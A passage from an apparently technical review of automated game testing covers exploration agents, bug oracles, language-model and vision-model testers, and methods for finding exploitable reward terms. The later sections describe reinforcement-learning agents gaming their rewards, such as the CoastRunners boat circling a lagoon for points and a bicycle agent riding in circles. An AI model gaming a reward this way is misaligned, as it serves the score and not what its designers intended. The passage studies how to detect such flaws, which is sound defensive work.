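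An archive based on position has a further weakness in such games. Suppose an agent reaches a locked gate without the key, and the software saves that state. If a later agent arrives with the key, the software doesn't save this more useful state, because the position is already in the archive. Restarts at the gate then always begin without the key. As with novelty rewards, the remedy is for the description of a state to include whether the agent has the key.

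### Populations that search in different directions

A single learning agent tends to settle on one way of playing. In the hockey study by Fuchs and colleagues, 20 separate training runs produced only two kinds of shot. Methods that maintain a diverse population are meant to prevent this.

Novelty search, introduced earlier, is one of them. It describes each candidate's behaviour with a few numbers, such as where the agent ended up, and usually scores the candidate by

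novelty = average distance to the k most similar behaviours

among the current population and the archive. Candidates with high scores produce the next generation by random variation. The method compares whole runs, whereas the novelty rewards in the previous section apply to single states. It can therefore favour an agent that visits familiar places in a new order, provided the behaviour description records the order.

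Quality-diversity methods also keep track of how well each candidate performs. The best-known one, MAP-Elites, divides the possible behaviours into a grid and stores the highest-scoring candidate in each cell. For the hockey game, the grid might have one axis for shot type and another for location. A new shot competes only with similar shots, so a strong one from close range can't replace a weaker one from the blue line. The developers end up with a collection of the goalkeeper's weaknesses instead of one or two. They still have to pick the axes, and the grid can't separate behaviours that differ in ways the axes don't measure.

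Wuji, a system for testing commercial games, uses a population for a different reason. Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2019) point out that some bugs appear only after a player has completed difficult earlier tasks. An agent that only explores may never complete those tasks, while one that only tries to win may pass the bug without triggering it. Wuji therefore trains its agents both to win the game and to explore its states, combining reinforcement learning with an evolutionary algorithm.

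Evolutionary methods with two objectives usually compare candidates on each objective separately instead of adding the scores. They discard a candidate only if another is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. Suppose one agent completes 90% of missions and visits 100 states, a second completes 40% and visits 300, and a third completes 30% and visits 200. The method discards the third agent because the second beats it on both measures. It keeps the first two because each beats the other on one measure. Adding the scores would require someone to decide in advance how many new states are worth one completed mission.

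Zheng and colleagues studied 1,349 real bugs from four commercial games and derived four oracles for recognising bugs. According to *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022), the oracles detect crashes, situations in which the player is stuck, games that are too easy or too hard, and invalid game states. Zheng and colleagues tested Wuji on a simple maze game and two commercial games. In the commercial games it found three previously unknown bugs, which the developers confirmed.

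Three bugs is a small sample, but they are better evidence than planted ones. *Towards Automated Video Game Testing* (2022) quotes a survey respondent who objected to research that relies on pre-defined bugs: "You don't want to find the bugs you already know about." However, according to *Agents in the Sandbox* (2025), which describes a system for reproducing Minecraft crashes, Wuji works only in predefined game areas and with a narrow set of actions.

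Designers can also create variety by hand with personas, which are agents with different preferences, such as fighting or collecting. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RIDGE that blends four personas into one agent. In the survival game Crafter, this agent reached both the crafting and the combat parts of the game, but it succeeded less often at each than an agent trained for that part alone. The test used only one game and three random seeds, but it suggests that separate specialists are worth the extra training when a bug may lie deep in one part of a game.

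### Exploring around a human route

A designer often knows how players are supposed to reach an area and wants to know whether there are other ways in. Curiosity-conditioned proximal trajectories, the method in *CCPT*, is meant for this question. People first record the intended route. The agents then explore at varying distances from it, with the reward

reward = α × curiosity + (1 − α) × imitation + goal

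The curiosity term is the bonus from random network distillation. The imitation term is high when a network trained to tell the agent's moves from the recorded ones scores them as similar. The goal term gives 10 points for every step the agent spends in the target area.

The software picks α at random between 0 and 1 at the start of each episode and gives the agent the value as an input. The agent earns the most reward by copying the human when α is near 0, and by finding a different way to the target when α is near 1. Training therefore produces one agent, and the tester can adjust how much it explores by setting α.

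The software also searches the stored episodes for suspicious routes. It selects episodes that reached the target and had an α of at least 0.5, averages the curiosity bonus over all steps of each one, and highlights the route if the average exceeds a threshold. Episodes with a low α keep retracing the human route throughout training, so the bonus along that route stays low, and a high average means that the agent reached the target by an unfamiliar path.

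The researchers tested four hard-to-reach areas on a map 500 metres square, with six demonstrations for each area and ten agents running in parallel. They had added bugs such as missing collision boxes. The comparison included agents with α fixed at 0.5, agents that used only imitation, and agents that used only curiosity.

| Method | States explored (millions) | Bugs found | Bugs highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
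| Varying α | 1.91 | 13 | 13 |
| Fixed α of 0.5 | 1.14 | 7 | 7 |
| Imitation only | 0.84 | 1 | 0 |
| Curiosity only | 2.39 | 10 | 3 |

Pure curiosity covered the most ground but found fewer bugs (10 against 13), and it failed to highlight seven of the 10, so a person had to spot them. The difference in highlighting is more convincing than the difference in bugs found, which could be due to chance. *CCPT* doesn't give the total number of bugs on the map, so the share each method missed is unknown.

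In one of the four areas, agents found a glitch that allowed unlimited jumps in the air and learned to use it to get over a wall. They also got over the wall by jumping from a prop placed too close to it. In a level based on the shooter *Doom*, agents slipped through a tiny gap between two walls to skip part of the route.

The filter misses some kinds of bugs. It considers only episodes that reach the target, so it doesn't highlight a hole that drops the player out of the map. It also averages over the whole route, so it can miss a brief exploit, such as slipping through one locked door on an otherwise normal path. Each area needs its own demonstrations and training run, and the agents can miss bugs far from the recorded route. The researchers suggest a second run that uses the suspicious routes from the first as demonstrations.

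Human play can also teach an agent to handle objects. Luo and colleagues describe Inspector, a testing agent from 2022 that uses only screenshots and so needs no access to the game's internal data. One component explores, another detects important objects, and a third investigates them in a human-like way. The last two learn from labelled screenshots and human demonstrations, so the method requires people to label images and play the game instead of working on its code.

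### Agents that pursue a designer's goal

If a team has no recorded route, it can place a goal on the map and reward agents for getting there. Bergdahl and colleagues did this in the level with the hollow wall. Agents gained reward for moving towards the goal and lost the same amount for moving away, so running back and forth earned nothing.

An agent therefore gained reward as soon as it passed through the wall. The same reward discourages routes that start by leading away from the goal, so an agent could miss a hidden path like this even if it were much faster overall.

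Agents that pursue a goal can also reach places that require skill. In a level with moving platforms, one goal lay beyond two thin ledges, and the agents reached it only at the end of training. Such training needs a lot of play. The agents took 88 million frames to reach 80% of the maximum reward in the hollow-wall level and 342 million in the level with moving platforms. Bergdahl and colleagues ran the games on four machines and trained on a fifth, a setup they estimate produced as many actions as 3,000 human players.

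Based on their production experience, they recommend using reinforcement learning alongside scripted tests and giving it single, well-isolated tasks. Luo and colleagues report that Electronic Arts later did this on *Battlefield 2042* and *Dead Space*, using trained agents for difficult navigation and scripted bots for other behaviour. A script can reliably set up a fight or open a menu, while a trained agent can find routes that would take a lot of work to script again each time the map changes.

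### A second agent that watches

In some levels, an action has an effect the agent can't see, such as when pressing a button in one room opens a door behind two walls. Ferdous and colleagues tried to solve this with cMarlTest, which they ran on the maze game Lab Recruits. One agent acts and learns, while a second only reports what it observes from its own location. The active agent gets a larger reward the more the current observation differs from the most similar one in memory.

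The researchers compared this pair with a single curious agent on levels of three sizes, with ten runs per level. Of the 15 levels, 12 produced results. The researchers measured connections between buttons and doors, as well as the share of possible door and button states that the agents observed.

On the medium levels, the pair covered more than 70% of the states and more than 50% of the connections, while the single agent covered less than 60% and less than 50%, respectively. On the large levels, the best coverage was only about 55%. The pair observed significantly more door and button states on nine of the 12 levels and was significantly faster on eight. The single agent was often slower because it got stuck in one part of the level.

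These results support giving the learner more information, but not necessarily through a second agent. A studio testing its own game can often read the status of every door from the program, an option the study did not include. The agents also chose high-level actions, such as going to a particular door, while separate software did the walking. This simplifies learning but makes the system a poor choice for finding holes in walls.

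### Language-model testers

Quests in online role-playing games are hard for all these methods. A quest might require the player to find a character, hand over a gift and defeat six enemies, and random actions are unlikely to complete these steps in the right order. A language model can read the instructions. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes TITAN, a tester that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o without further training.

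TITAN converts the game's data into a short text, for example by reporting the player's health as high, medium or low. It suggests about five relevant actions, and the model picks one. A record of states and actions from earlier runs helps the model avoid approaches that have already failed. After 20 actions without progress, the model reviews a screenshot and the recent history, and either proposes another approach or reports a possible bug. TITAN also watches for crashes and unusually slow actions.

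Wang and colleagues tested it on 20 quests from two commercial games, which they call Game A and Game B. The quests contained bugs known to the developers but not to the testers. The comparison included a version of Wuji that the researchers had rebuilt, ReAct (a general method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and acting), and three professional human testers who were new to both games.

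TITAN completed 95% of the quests, compared with 83% for ReAct, 82% for Wuji and 100% for the human testers. In Game A it found nine bugs, while ReAct and Wuji each found five and the human testers found two. In Game B it found six. The paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for the other testers in Game B, but TITAN found the most bugs in both.

The human testers visited only 27% of the counted states in Game A and 41% in Game B because they concentrated on finishing the quests efficiently. Experienced testers told to break the game might have done much better. The rebuilt Wuji also had at most 60 minutes of training and exploration per quest, which is fair for a game that changes every day but less so for one that stays the same for weeks.

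TITAN also found four previously unknown bugs, and Wang and colleagues describe three. A missing file kept collision data from loading, so the character could pass through walls and floors into empty space. The game froze when a player used a certain item through an on-screen button instead of the inventory. A quest that required six kills sometimes ended after five. A novelty reward based on position could plausibly have led agents to the first bug, but it would have given them no reason to look for the other two.

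About 30% of TITAN's alarms were false, mostly because the text summary did not represent the game correctly. When the researchers removed the summary in Game A, quest completion fell from 96% to 72% and the number of bugs found fell from nine to six. Removing the review step had a smaller effect, with 90% completion and seven bugs found, although the paper calls that step the most important component.

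Wang and colleagues expect weaker results in games that depend on reflexes or have little story, because the model's general knowledge of how games work helps less there. They tested only GPT-4o, and much stronger models have appeared since, so the bug counts are probably out of date. The GBQA benchmark may give a better comparison of newer models. Luo and colleagues report that it contains 30 games with 124 human-verified injected bugs at three levels of difficulty.

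Other recent testing methods focus on changes to a game. Luo and colleagues describe SMART, which turns differences between two versions of the code into goals for an agent, and SAGE, which uses update notes to decide which tests to run first. Both have been tried on cooking and Minecraft-style tasks. SAGE's experiments used predefined conditions to detect bugs, so the language model helped to reach bugs but did not have to recognise them. The survey also warns that an agent can run a changed function without trying the rare combination of inputs that makes it fail.

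### Matching the method to the game

Most of these studies report coverage, but the method with the highest coverage may not find the most bugs. In *GBGallery*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested five automated techniques on 76 real bugs that they had put back into five games from the Chinese company NetEase. Bug detection was more closely related to the number of game states covered than to the share of code run. All five techniques did poorly on bugs in corner cases.

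State coverage is therefore a reasonable way to compare two settings of the same method, but it is less reliable for choosing between methods. Pure curiosity in *CCPT* explored more states than the combined method but found fewer bugs. TITAN covered 61% of states and found eight bugs without its list of suggested actions, and covered 65% but found six without its text summary. A team that has the resources should run two candidate methods for the same time on an old version of its game and count how many of the since-fixed bugs each one finds.

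| Situation | Method to try first | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Large map, and the game can restore earlier states | Random actions from saved states (Lu and colleagues) | Misses bugs that depend on anything the state description omits |
| Bugs that appear only after difficult fights or missions | Population with winning and exploring as objectives (Zheng and colleagues) | Needs training and a defined area and set of actions |
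| One area with a known intended route | Curiosity around demonstrations (*CCPT*) | Needs a new run for each area |
| Suspected shortcut to a place that takes skill to reach | Reward for approaching a goal (Bergdahl and colleagues) | Settles on one route |
| Switches with effects out of sight | Active agent with an observer (Ferdous and colleagues), or direct access to game data | Tested for coverage only |
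| Quests with written instructions and frequent updates | Language-model tester (Wang and colleagues) | False alarms |

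## Telling a bug from a merely unusual event

A search produces many strange states, and someone still has to decide which are bugs. Software testers call this the oracle problem. In the *CCPT* experiments, agents driven only by curiosity visited 2.39 million states and found ten bugs. A rule that wrongly flagged one harmless state in a thousand would have produced about 2,400 false alarms for ten bugs. Novelty isn't enough to identify bugs, since most new states are harmless and some bugs occur in familiar places.

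Some oracles need no knowledge of the game's design, while others need a designer to write rules for each game. Vision-language models need few written rules but make many mistakes.

### Crashes and hangs

The simplest oracle raises an alarm when the program exits with an error or draws no new frame for, say, ten seconds. It works on any game. False alarms typically come from slow loading screens and test machines that run out of memory.

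This oracle misses every fault that leaves the game running, including all the flaws in Gordillo and colleagues' map. Luo and colleagues cite a study of NetEase bug reports in which graphical glitches were common and crash-only testing missed them. Even a freeze can go unnoticed. When curious agents kept a rally going until the *Pong* emulator stopped responding, the background colours kept changing, so a check for new frames would have missed the freeze. A tester would have had to check whether the agents' actions still had any effect.

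### Rules that must always hold

An invariant is a statement that should be true in every state of the game. Physics supplies some of them. If no motor, spring or explosion acts on an object, its energy per kilogram,

energy = ½v² + gh

should never rise, where v is its speed, h its height and g the strength of gravity. A crate dropped from 5 metres starts with 49 joules per kilogram and lands at about 9.9 metres per second. If it bounces up at 15 metres per second, it has over 112 joules per kilogram, so the physics engine has created energy. A similar check on characters, with an allowance for normal jumps, would probably have caught the gap that threw Gordillo and colleagues' agents into the sky.

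The typical false alarm comes from a deliberate exception to normal physics, such as a trampoline. Luo and colleagues advise testers to use the game's own contact rules and tolerances, because designers don't always want realistic physics. Some tolerance is also necessary because rounding errors create small gains in energy, but the check then misses any real fault smaller than the tolerance.

Another common invariant is that solid objects must not overlap. A check might flag any character whose body is more than 10 centimetres inside a wall. It will raise false alarms when, for example, an animation pushes a character's arm through a door. It can also miss real faults. The hollow wall in Bergdahl and colleagues' level had no collision mesh, so a check for overlapping collision meshes would have missed a character inside it. To catch this fault, the check needs separate information about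 where the wall should be, such as its visible shape.

### A test with 45 planted bugs

Many rules apply only to one game. In *Automated Video Game Testing Using Synthetic and Human-Like Agents*, Ariyurek, Betin-Can and Surer (2019) asked the developer to draw a graph of the story, in which, for example, the player picks up a key and then leaves through a door. Their oracle raised an alarm if the game departed from the graph, for example by letting a player win without the key. It also checked rules the graph left out, which were that the player never overlapped a wall and died only after touching fire. It did not check for visual glitches.

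The researchers made three small grid games with four levels each. In Game A, the player fetches a key and goes to the door. Game B adds a fire to put out, and in Game C the player must assemble the key from parts. They planted 45 bugs by removing, reordering or adding rules in the games' code. Arıyürek's thesis, *Automated Video Game Testing Using Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), describes a level of Game B in which the player could push a water bucket into a wall, or walk through a wall and finish without the key.

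Fifteen people with varying experience tested the games. They knew the rules but got no instructions on what to test, and they produced 427 recorded runs. The researchers compared them with three kinds of agent:

- The baseline agent followed the paths in the story graph.
- The synthetic agent followed the same paths but added one action that should not advance the story, such as attacking the key or walking into a wall. It tried these additions one at a time, because a crash caused by one could have hidden bugs that another would reveal.
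- The human-like agents pursued goals that an algorithm had inferred from the testers' recordings. For each level, the algorithm used a tester's recordings from the other three levels of the same game.

The table shows the share of bugs each found. The agent results are for agents that used Sarsa(λ), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The figures for individual testers are 95% confidence intervals.

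| Tester | Game A | Game B | Game C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers, combined | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Human testers, individually | 43–56% | 30–46% | 27–44% |
| Human-like agents, combined | 100% | 90% | 70% |
| Synthetic agent | 100% | 76% | 70% |
| Baseline agent | 30% | 43% | 10% |

The baseline agent missed most of the bugs, so completing the game in the intended ways is a poor test. In Game A, the agent never needed more than 15 actions, while some people used over 100. The synthetic agent found far more bugs by adding a single action per run. It also did better than most individual testers, but the testers found different bugs from one another, and as a group they beat it in the two larger games.

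Randomness also helped find bugs. Ariyurek and colleagues also ran agents based on Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses moves by simulating what might follow. These agents found fewer bugs on average, but different runs found different bugs. Over five runs, the human-like tree-search agent found 90% of the bugs in Game C, while the Sarsa(λ) version found 70%. In Game A, the tree-search agent sometimes found a fake wall that the original tester had never tried to walk through.

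These results show how well the agents reach bugs, but they are weak evidence about the oracle because the researchers both planted the bugs and wrote the rules for detecting them. In a commercial game, some bugs will break rules that nobody thought to write down.

### Comparing two builds

If nobody has written down the correct outcome, a tester may be able to use another version of the game as a reference. The tester replays the same actions from the same starting state in both versions and compares the character's position, health and inventory after each step.

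Luo and colleagues describe a test of this kind for PuzzleJAX, a system that translates puzzle games to run on graphics processors. Its developers took sequences of actions found in the original game engine and replayed them in the translated games. Of 20,308 levels, 87% passed. That left the developers about 2,600 levels to investigate, without anyone having to write rules for each puzzle.

The comparison misses any bug that both versions share. Its false alarms typically come from deliberate changes. If a designer lowers a character's jump, every old recording that includes a high jump will fail. A second simulator can serve as the reference when no earlier version exists, but two physics engines rarely handle friction and contact in exactly the same way, and small differences can grow over a long run.

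### Comparing two runs

A tester can also check whether two runs of the same game satisfy a relation that should hold between them. This approach, called metamorphic testing, works even if nobody knows the correct result of either run.

The frame rate should not affect how high a character can jump. Suppose a game updates the character's speed and then its position once per frame. With a take-off speed of 5 metres per second and gravity of 10 metres per second squared, the jump reaches 1.17 metres at 30 frames per second and 1.21 metres at 60. Only players with faster computers can then reach a ledge 1.19 metres high. Neither jump looks wrong on its own, but comparing them reveals the bug.

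Similarly, saving and reloading a game should leave the inventory unchanged, and mirroring a level should mirror the path that a given set of moves produces. These checks miss faults that affect both runs equally, such as a hole in a wall that is there at either frame rate. False alarms usually come from randomness, such as when an enemy turns left in one run and right in the other. To prevent them, the tester starts both runs with the same random seed, the number from which the game generates all its random choices.

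### Judging by sight

Some faults, such as a character whose arm bends backwards, are obvious to a person but hard to express as a rule. Vision-language models could in principle spot them from screenshots. In *VideoGameQA-Bench*, Taesiri, Ghildyal and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on nine tasks, using scenes they built themselves and material from more than 800 games.

| Task | Best accuracy | Model |
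|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an image shows a glitch | 82.8% | GPT-4o |
| Decide whether a video shows a glitch | 78.1% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Detect unacceptable changes between two versions of a scene | 45.2% | o4-mini |
| Find where a glitch begins in a 50-second video, to within 5 seconds | 36.0% | Gemini 2.0 Flash |

The models had particular trouble detecting unnatural body poses, slight overlaps between objects (such as fingers sinking into an apple), and scenes that break common sense (such as a character aiming a gun that isn't there). Their most common false alarm was reporting that objects overlapped when they did not. Most of the models received only one frame per second of each video, so they could miss a brief flicker.

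Accuracy on a benchmark can be misleading. Gemma 3 scored 47% by calling nearly every image a glitch, since about half the images contained one. Most frames of real play contain no glitch. If GPT-4o misjudged glitch-free images at its overall error rate of about 17%, it would raise about 600 false alarms in an hour of glitch-free footage sampled once per second. Taesiri and colleagues conclude that false alarms could overwhelm human testers and that fully automatic detection might not yet be practical.

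In *How Far Can VLMs Go for Visual Bug Detection?*, Lu, Senchenko and colleagues (2026) tried the idea on footage from Electronic Arts, which runs automated tests overnight to look for crashes but rarely has people watch the recordings. They took 100 videos of one shooter game, 41 hours in total, and extracted 19,738 frames that captured major visual changes. GPT-4.1-mini flagged about 2,000 of these as showing bugs. Averaged across videos, half the flagged frames showed a real bug, and the model judged 72% of all frames correctly.

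A list of 2,000 frames is short enough for people to review, but the model seems to have missed many bugs. If the averages held for the whole collection, it would have misclassified about 5,500 frames. Only about 1,000 of those could be false alarms, so the other 4,500 would be buggy frames that it classified as normal. This estimate is rough because longer videos contribute more frames and a single researcher labelled all the frames.

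Two attempts to improve the results helped little. Having a second model review each decision raised the share of correct alarms from 50% to 55% at best. Adding similar past bug reports to the instructions raised it to 57% at best. Choosing those reports by image similarity made the results worse, because the matching images often came from reports of unrelated bugs. Both methods doubled the cost.

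The kinds of bug detected matter even more for exploit searches. In a sample of 1,000 detections, 47% were error messages that the test software printed on the screen, which a program could read directly from the logs. Only 3% concerned physics or collisions. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and Lu, Senchenko and colleagues used only small, cheap ones, so current models may well do better. But even a better model can't detect a fault that doesn't appear on the screen, such as the game adding an item to the inventory twice without showing it.

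When a tester can write a rule, it is usually a better choice than a model's judgement. Luo and colleagues tested both on 100 games built by AI agents, in which people had labelled whether each behaviour was correct. Programs that checked the behaviour directly reached a balanced accuracy of 93%, compared with 78% for a model that watched video. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on correct and faulty behaviour, so a judge can't score well by always giving the same answer.) But visual scores from a model agreed fairly closely with people's ratings of gameplay clips, which suggests using models to judge how a game looks and programs to check how it works.

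### From an alarm to a confirmed bug

An alarm becomes useful once a developer can reproduce the event, which requires a record of the game version, the starting state, the random seed and every action. The tester replays the actions and checks whether the same alarm goes off.

If the event does not recur when the tester replays the same actions from the same seed, the cause may be something the seed doesn't control, such as the timing of network messages. The tester should replay the sequence several times before dismissing the event. A bug that appears in 8 of 30 attempts, as the million-point bug did for the best Q\*bert policy, has a 21% chance of not appearing in five replays and a 4% chance of not appearing in ten.

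When a search restarts from saved states, the tester also needs to check that ordinary play can reach the suspected bug. If the archive stores only coordinates, a restart may put the agent somewhere without the speed, health or items that a player would have on arrival. Luo and colleagues raise the same issue for tools that place a game directly in a chosen state, because such a tool can test a rule without showing that ordinary play ever leads to that state. The tester can check this by joining the recorded segments and replaying them from the normal start of the game.

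Next, the tester shortens the sequence. Suppose an agent triggers a bug at the end of a 3,000-step episode, and only the last 40 actions matter. The tester removes the first half and replays the rest. If the bug still occurs, the tester halves the sequence again, and after six cuts about 47 actions remain. When a cut makes the bug disappear, the tester puts those actions back and tries removing a smaller block. Programmers call this delta debugging, and software can do it automatically.

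Movement complicates the procedure, because deleting one early step changes where the character stands for the rest of the run. Starting from a saved state close to the bug helps, as does replacing deleted actions with waiting. A short sequence often reveals the cause. If the only actions left are opening and closing a chest, the developer knows where to look for the bug that copied the key.

Grouping duplicate reports saves further work. Ariyurek and colleagues counted repeated occurrences of a bug as one. Lu, Senchenko and colleagues found that faults in menus and on-screen displays often lasted several consecutive frames and produced an alarm for each, and they suggest grouping frames by visual similarity or type of bug. A developer can group crashes by the line of code where the program failed, and broken invariants by rule and location. If the groups are too broad, two holes in the same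 wall can be counted as one bug, and the developer might close one hole and mark both as fixed.

The last step is to separate bugs from intended tricks, which no general rule can do. In many shooters, a player can fire a rocket at the ground and ride the explosion onto a high ledge. An energy check would flag this, and a check for unexpected routes might too, but some designers build levels around it. *VideoGameQA-Bench* includes normal images in which objects overlap on purpose. *Open-Ended Video Game Glitch Detection with Agentic Reasoning and Temporal Grounding* (2026) tests whether models can tell glitches from strange but valid events, using 5,238 videos from 120 games. Its proposed detector uses a memory of information about the game and checks suspected glitches in a debate stage. For a new mechanic in an unreleased game, though, the only way to find out whether a behavior is intended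 is to check the design documents or ask the designer.

### Flaws that matter only to a learning agent

Rare bugs matter more in a training environment than in a game made for people, because training runs through far more episodes than a person plays. Suppose a glitch occurs by chance in one episode out of 10,000. A person who plays 100 episodes has about a 1% chance of seeing it, so a studio can reasonably leave some bugs like this alone. In a training run of a million episodes, it will occur about 100 times even if the agent learns nothing. If the glitch increases the reward, each occurrence also makes the actions that led to it more likely.

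Repeating a glitch that gives one point at a time can give a higher score than finishing the level, as in the earlier example of points for running in a circle. Few human players would bother, but training would favour it once the agent could perform the glitch reliably.

Ariyurek and colleagues wanted their testing agents to walk into walls to check that the walls were solid, but an agent that earned a reward for hitting a wall could keep hitting it forever. They added a memory that counted each interaction and stopped the reward after a set number of repeats, one for walls and three for movable objects. A game's own scoring may not limit repeated rewards in this way.

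Bugs therefore have a different order of priority in a training environment than in a game for human players. A missing texture may be the first thing a player notices, but it doesn't affect an agent that receives positions as numbers. A door that occasionally gives a point twice deserves attention if an agent can go back through it without limit, even though players may never report it.

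## Searching for exploitable terms in a reward function

A curious agent can walk through a door that gives the specified reward twice and still give a tester no reason to inspect the door, because the agent's novelty reward for the doorway fades while the specified reward continues.

The best-known flaw of this kind comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that researchers trained on the score, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average the agent scored 20% more than human players.

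### Why a novelty search misses the loop

In a simplified version with invented numbers, a boat earns 12 points in total by finishing the course, which ends the episode. In the lagoon, a six-step loop passes three targets worth 1 point each, and every target reappears by the time the boat returns. After four loops, or 24 steps, the boat has earned as much as it would by finishing, and it can keep earning more. In 100 steps, it can complete 16 loops and earn 48 points.

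An agent that seeks novelty will probably enter the lagoon, because the lagoon is off the main route. It might loop twice, earning 6 points, before the novelty bonus there falls below what it can get elsewhere. If the tester sorts the recorded episodes by score, this one may well rank below every finished race.

An agent trained on the score can find the loop, as OpenAI's agent did without anyone looking for it. But the agent has to reach the lagoon before it settles on another way of playing, and each training run tests only one version of the reward. A tester can instead have agents explore without the specified reward, then use a program to calculate what an agent maximising that reward would do with the moves they recorded.

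### Planning on recorded moves

During the search, the software stores each move as a state, an action, the next state and the specified reward, which the exploring agents never see. A planner then works out the best policy that uses only stored moves. The standard method, value iteration, starts with no steps left and works backwards:

V(s, h) = max over recorded actions of [reward + V(s′, h − 1)]

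Here V(s, h) is the highest total the agent can earn from state s with h steps left, s′ is the next state, and V(s, 0) is zero.

One recorded trip round the lagoon takes six moves and ends where it began. From that starting state, the planner finds 3 points with six steps left, 6 points with 12 steps left by using the same six moves twice, and 48 points with 96 steps left. No agent has to go round a second time, and the planner can even join half a loop from one episode to half a loop from another.

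This depends on how a state is described. If the description contains only the boat's position, the planner treats a target as always giving reward, so it would report an endless loop even if the targets never came back. If the description includes a clock, no state repeats and the planner can't detect the closed loop. The time counter in MiniHack caused the same problem for novelty bonuses. For this game, the description should include the boat's position and speed and which targets are present, with a timer for each missing one. The tester should still replay the plan in the real game for several loops, since the planner may have joined moves that can't be made in sequence.

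The planner also needs the same episode length and discount factor as the training run. At γ = 0.95, looping forever is worth just under 10 points, so an immediate reward of 12 points would be better. At γ = 0.99, the loop is worth almost 50. Screening at the lower discount factor could therefore approve a reward function that fails when training uses the higher one.

Gordillo and colleagues' connectivity graph already stores moves between visited points. If a team added the specified reward to each move, an ordinary computer could quickly plan across 25,000 points. The main weakness would be their 5-metre threshold, because an agent that ends a move near a point cannot always make the next move recorded from that point.

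A planner normally returns one best policy, so it can find a loop worth 3 points and miss a second one worth 2. The tester can delete the first loop from the record and plan again. Graph algorithms can also list the loops with the highest average reward per step, which avoids repeating the whole calculation.

If chance affects the game, the planner needs recordings of repeated attempts to estimate how often each move succeeds, because a boat that got round the lagoon once may have been lucky.

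### The closed-loop test

Many paying loops come from reward shaping, which means adding small rewards along the way to help an agent learn. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that can't create such loops. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

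Without discounting, γ is 1 and the extra rewards round any closed loop cancel. For a loop through states A, B and C, the sum is

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate this with a bicycle on a short path. The bicycle loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back. If the extra reward instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each position closer to the goal, a step back loses 4 points. Going forward and back then loses 2 points, the same as without the extra reward.

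Klassen also quotes a real case. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

Whenever a recorded run returns to an earlier state, the testing software adds up the shaping rewards collected in between and flags a positive sum. Bergdahl and colleagues' reward for approaching a goal should pass this test, because the agent lost as much by moving away as it gained by moving closer. The boat's loop fails with a sum of 3, if the target points count as shaping. DeepMind (2020) describes them as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it wasn't based on a potential.

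A positive sum is a warning that still needs checking. If a loop gains 1 point from shaping but loses 6 to time penalties, no trained agent will repeat it for the points. The test also applies only to the extra rewards, because the main reward may be designed to reward repetition. For example, a juggling robot should receive some reward for every catch.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is safe in every environment. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022), knowing that some moves are impossible usually doesn't give a designer more freedom. As long as the agent can choose between the remaining moves, only potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged whatever the main reward is.

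Discounting complicates the arithmetic. Jenner and colleagues give the discounted shaping total for a run of T steps from s₀ to s_T as

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

For a six-step loop at γ = 0.99 from a state with a potential of −10, this comes to about +0.59, even though the shaping is harmless. A tester who knows the potential should compare the sum with the value from this formula instead of zero.

The loop test can also pass a reward that has a different fault. Suppose an agent is next to a goal, in a position with a potential of 20. The goal gives a reward of 5 and has a potential of 0, and there is no discounting. Entering the goal earns 5 − 20 = −15, while waiting for the time limit earns 0. Every closed loop adds up to zero, but the best policy is to wait outside the goal. The guarantee fails because the time limit ends the episode before the agent loses the potential it gained on the way.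 A planner that calculates totals for whole episodes would catch this. It could also catch exploits that have no loop, such as the tall creatures that earned a high speed score by falling over, provided the search had recorded a fall.

### What guaranteed coverage would cost

The planner can't use a move that the search never recorded. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much exploration is enough for a planner to do well with any reward function. It assumes an environment with S distinct states, A actions and episodes of H steps, where the agent can see the exact state and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. The agent first explores without any reward. The planner is then given a reward function, which may be chosen to make the task as hard as possible, and has to find a policy whose expected total reward is within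 ε of the best.

Their algorithm succeeds with probability at least 1 − p after at most

c × [H⁵S²Aι/ε² + S⁴AH⁷ι³/ε]

episodes, where c is a constant and ι = log(SAH/(pε)).

For each state and time step, the algorithm assigns a reward of 1 for reaching that state at that step and uses an existing learning method to find policies that get there. It then repeatedly runs a policy chosen at random from these, taking a random action at the target state, and records what happens. The planner uses these records to estimate the probability of each outcome. The algorithm doesn't need to cover states that every policy is very unlikely to reach, because they can hardly change the expected total reward.

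Reward-free exploration suits reward testing because one record of play works for any number of reward functions. If the team changes the value of a target, it can rerun the planner without playing the game again. Jin and colleagues report that this flexibility requires more exploration than a single known reward does, by a factor of S, the number of states.

The guarantee doesn't carry over directly to a large game. Jin and colleagues also proved that in the hardest environments, any algorithm needs on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes. If the states are the 25,000 points on Gordillo and colleagues' map, and we assume ten actions and an allowed error of 10% of the maximum total reward, this comes to about 625 billion episodes, ignoring constants. If each episode took one minute, the 320 agents would need around 3,700 years.

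A real map is much easier than the worst case, because a move can lead to only a few nearby places. But position alone doesn't satisfy the assumption that the agent sees the exact state, because speed, health and missing targets also affect what happens next. Adding them to the state description increases S, whose square appears in the bound.

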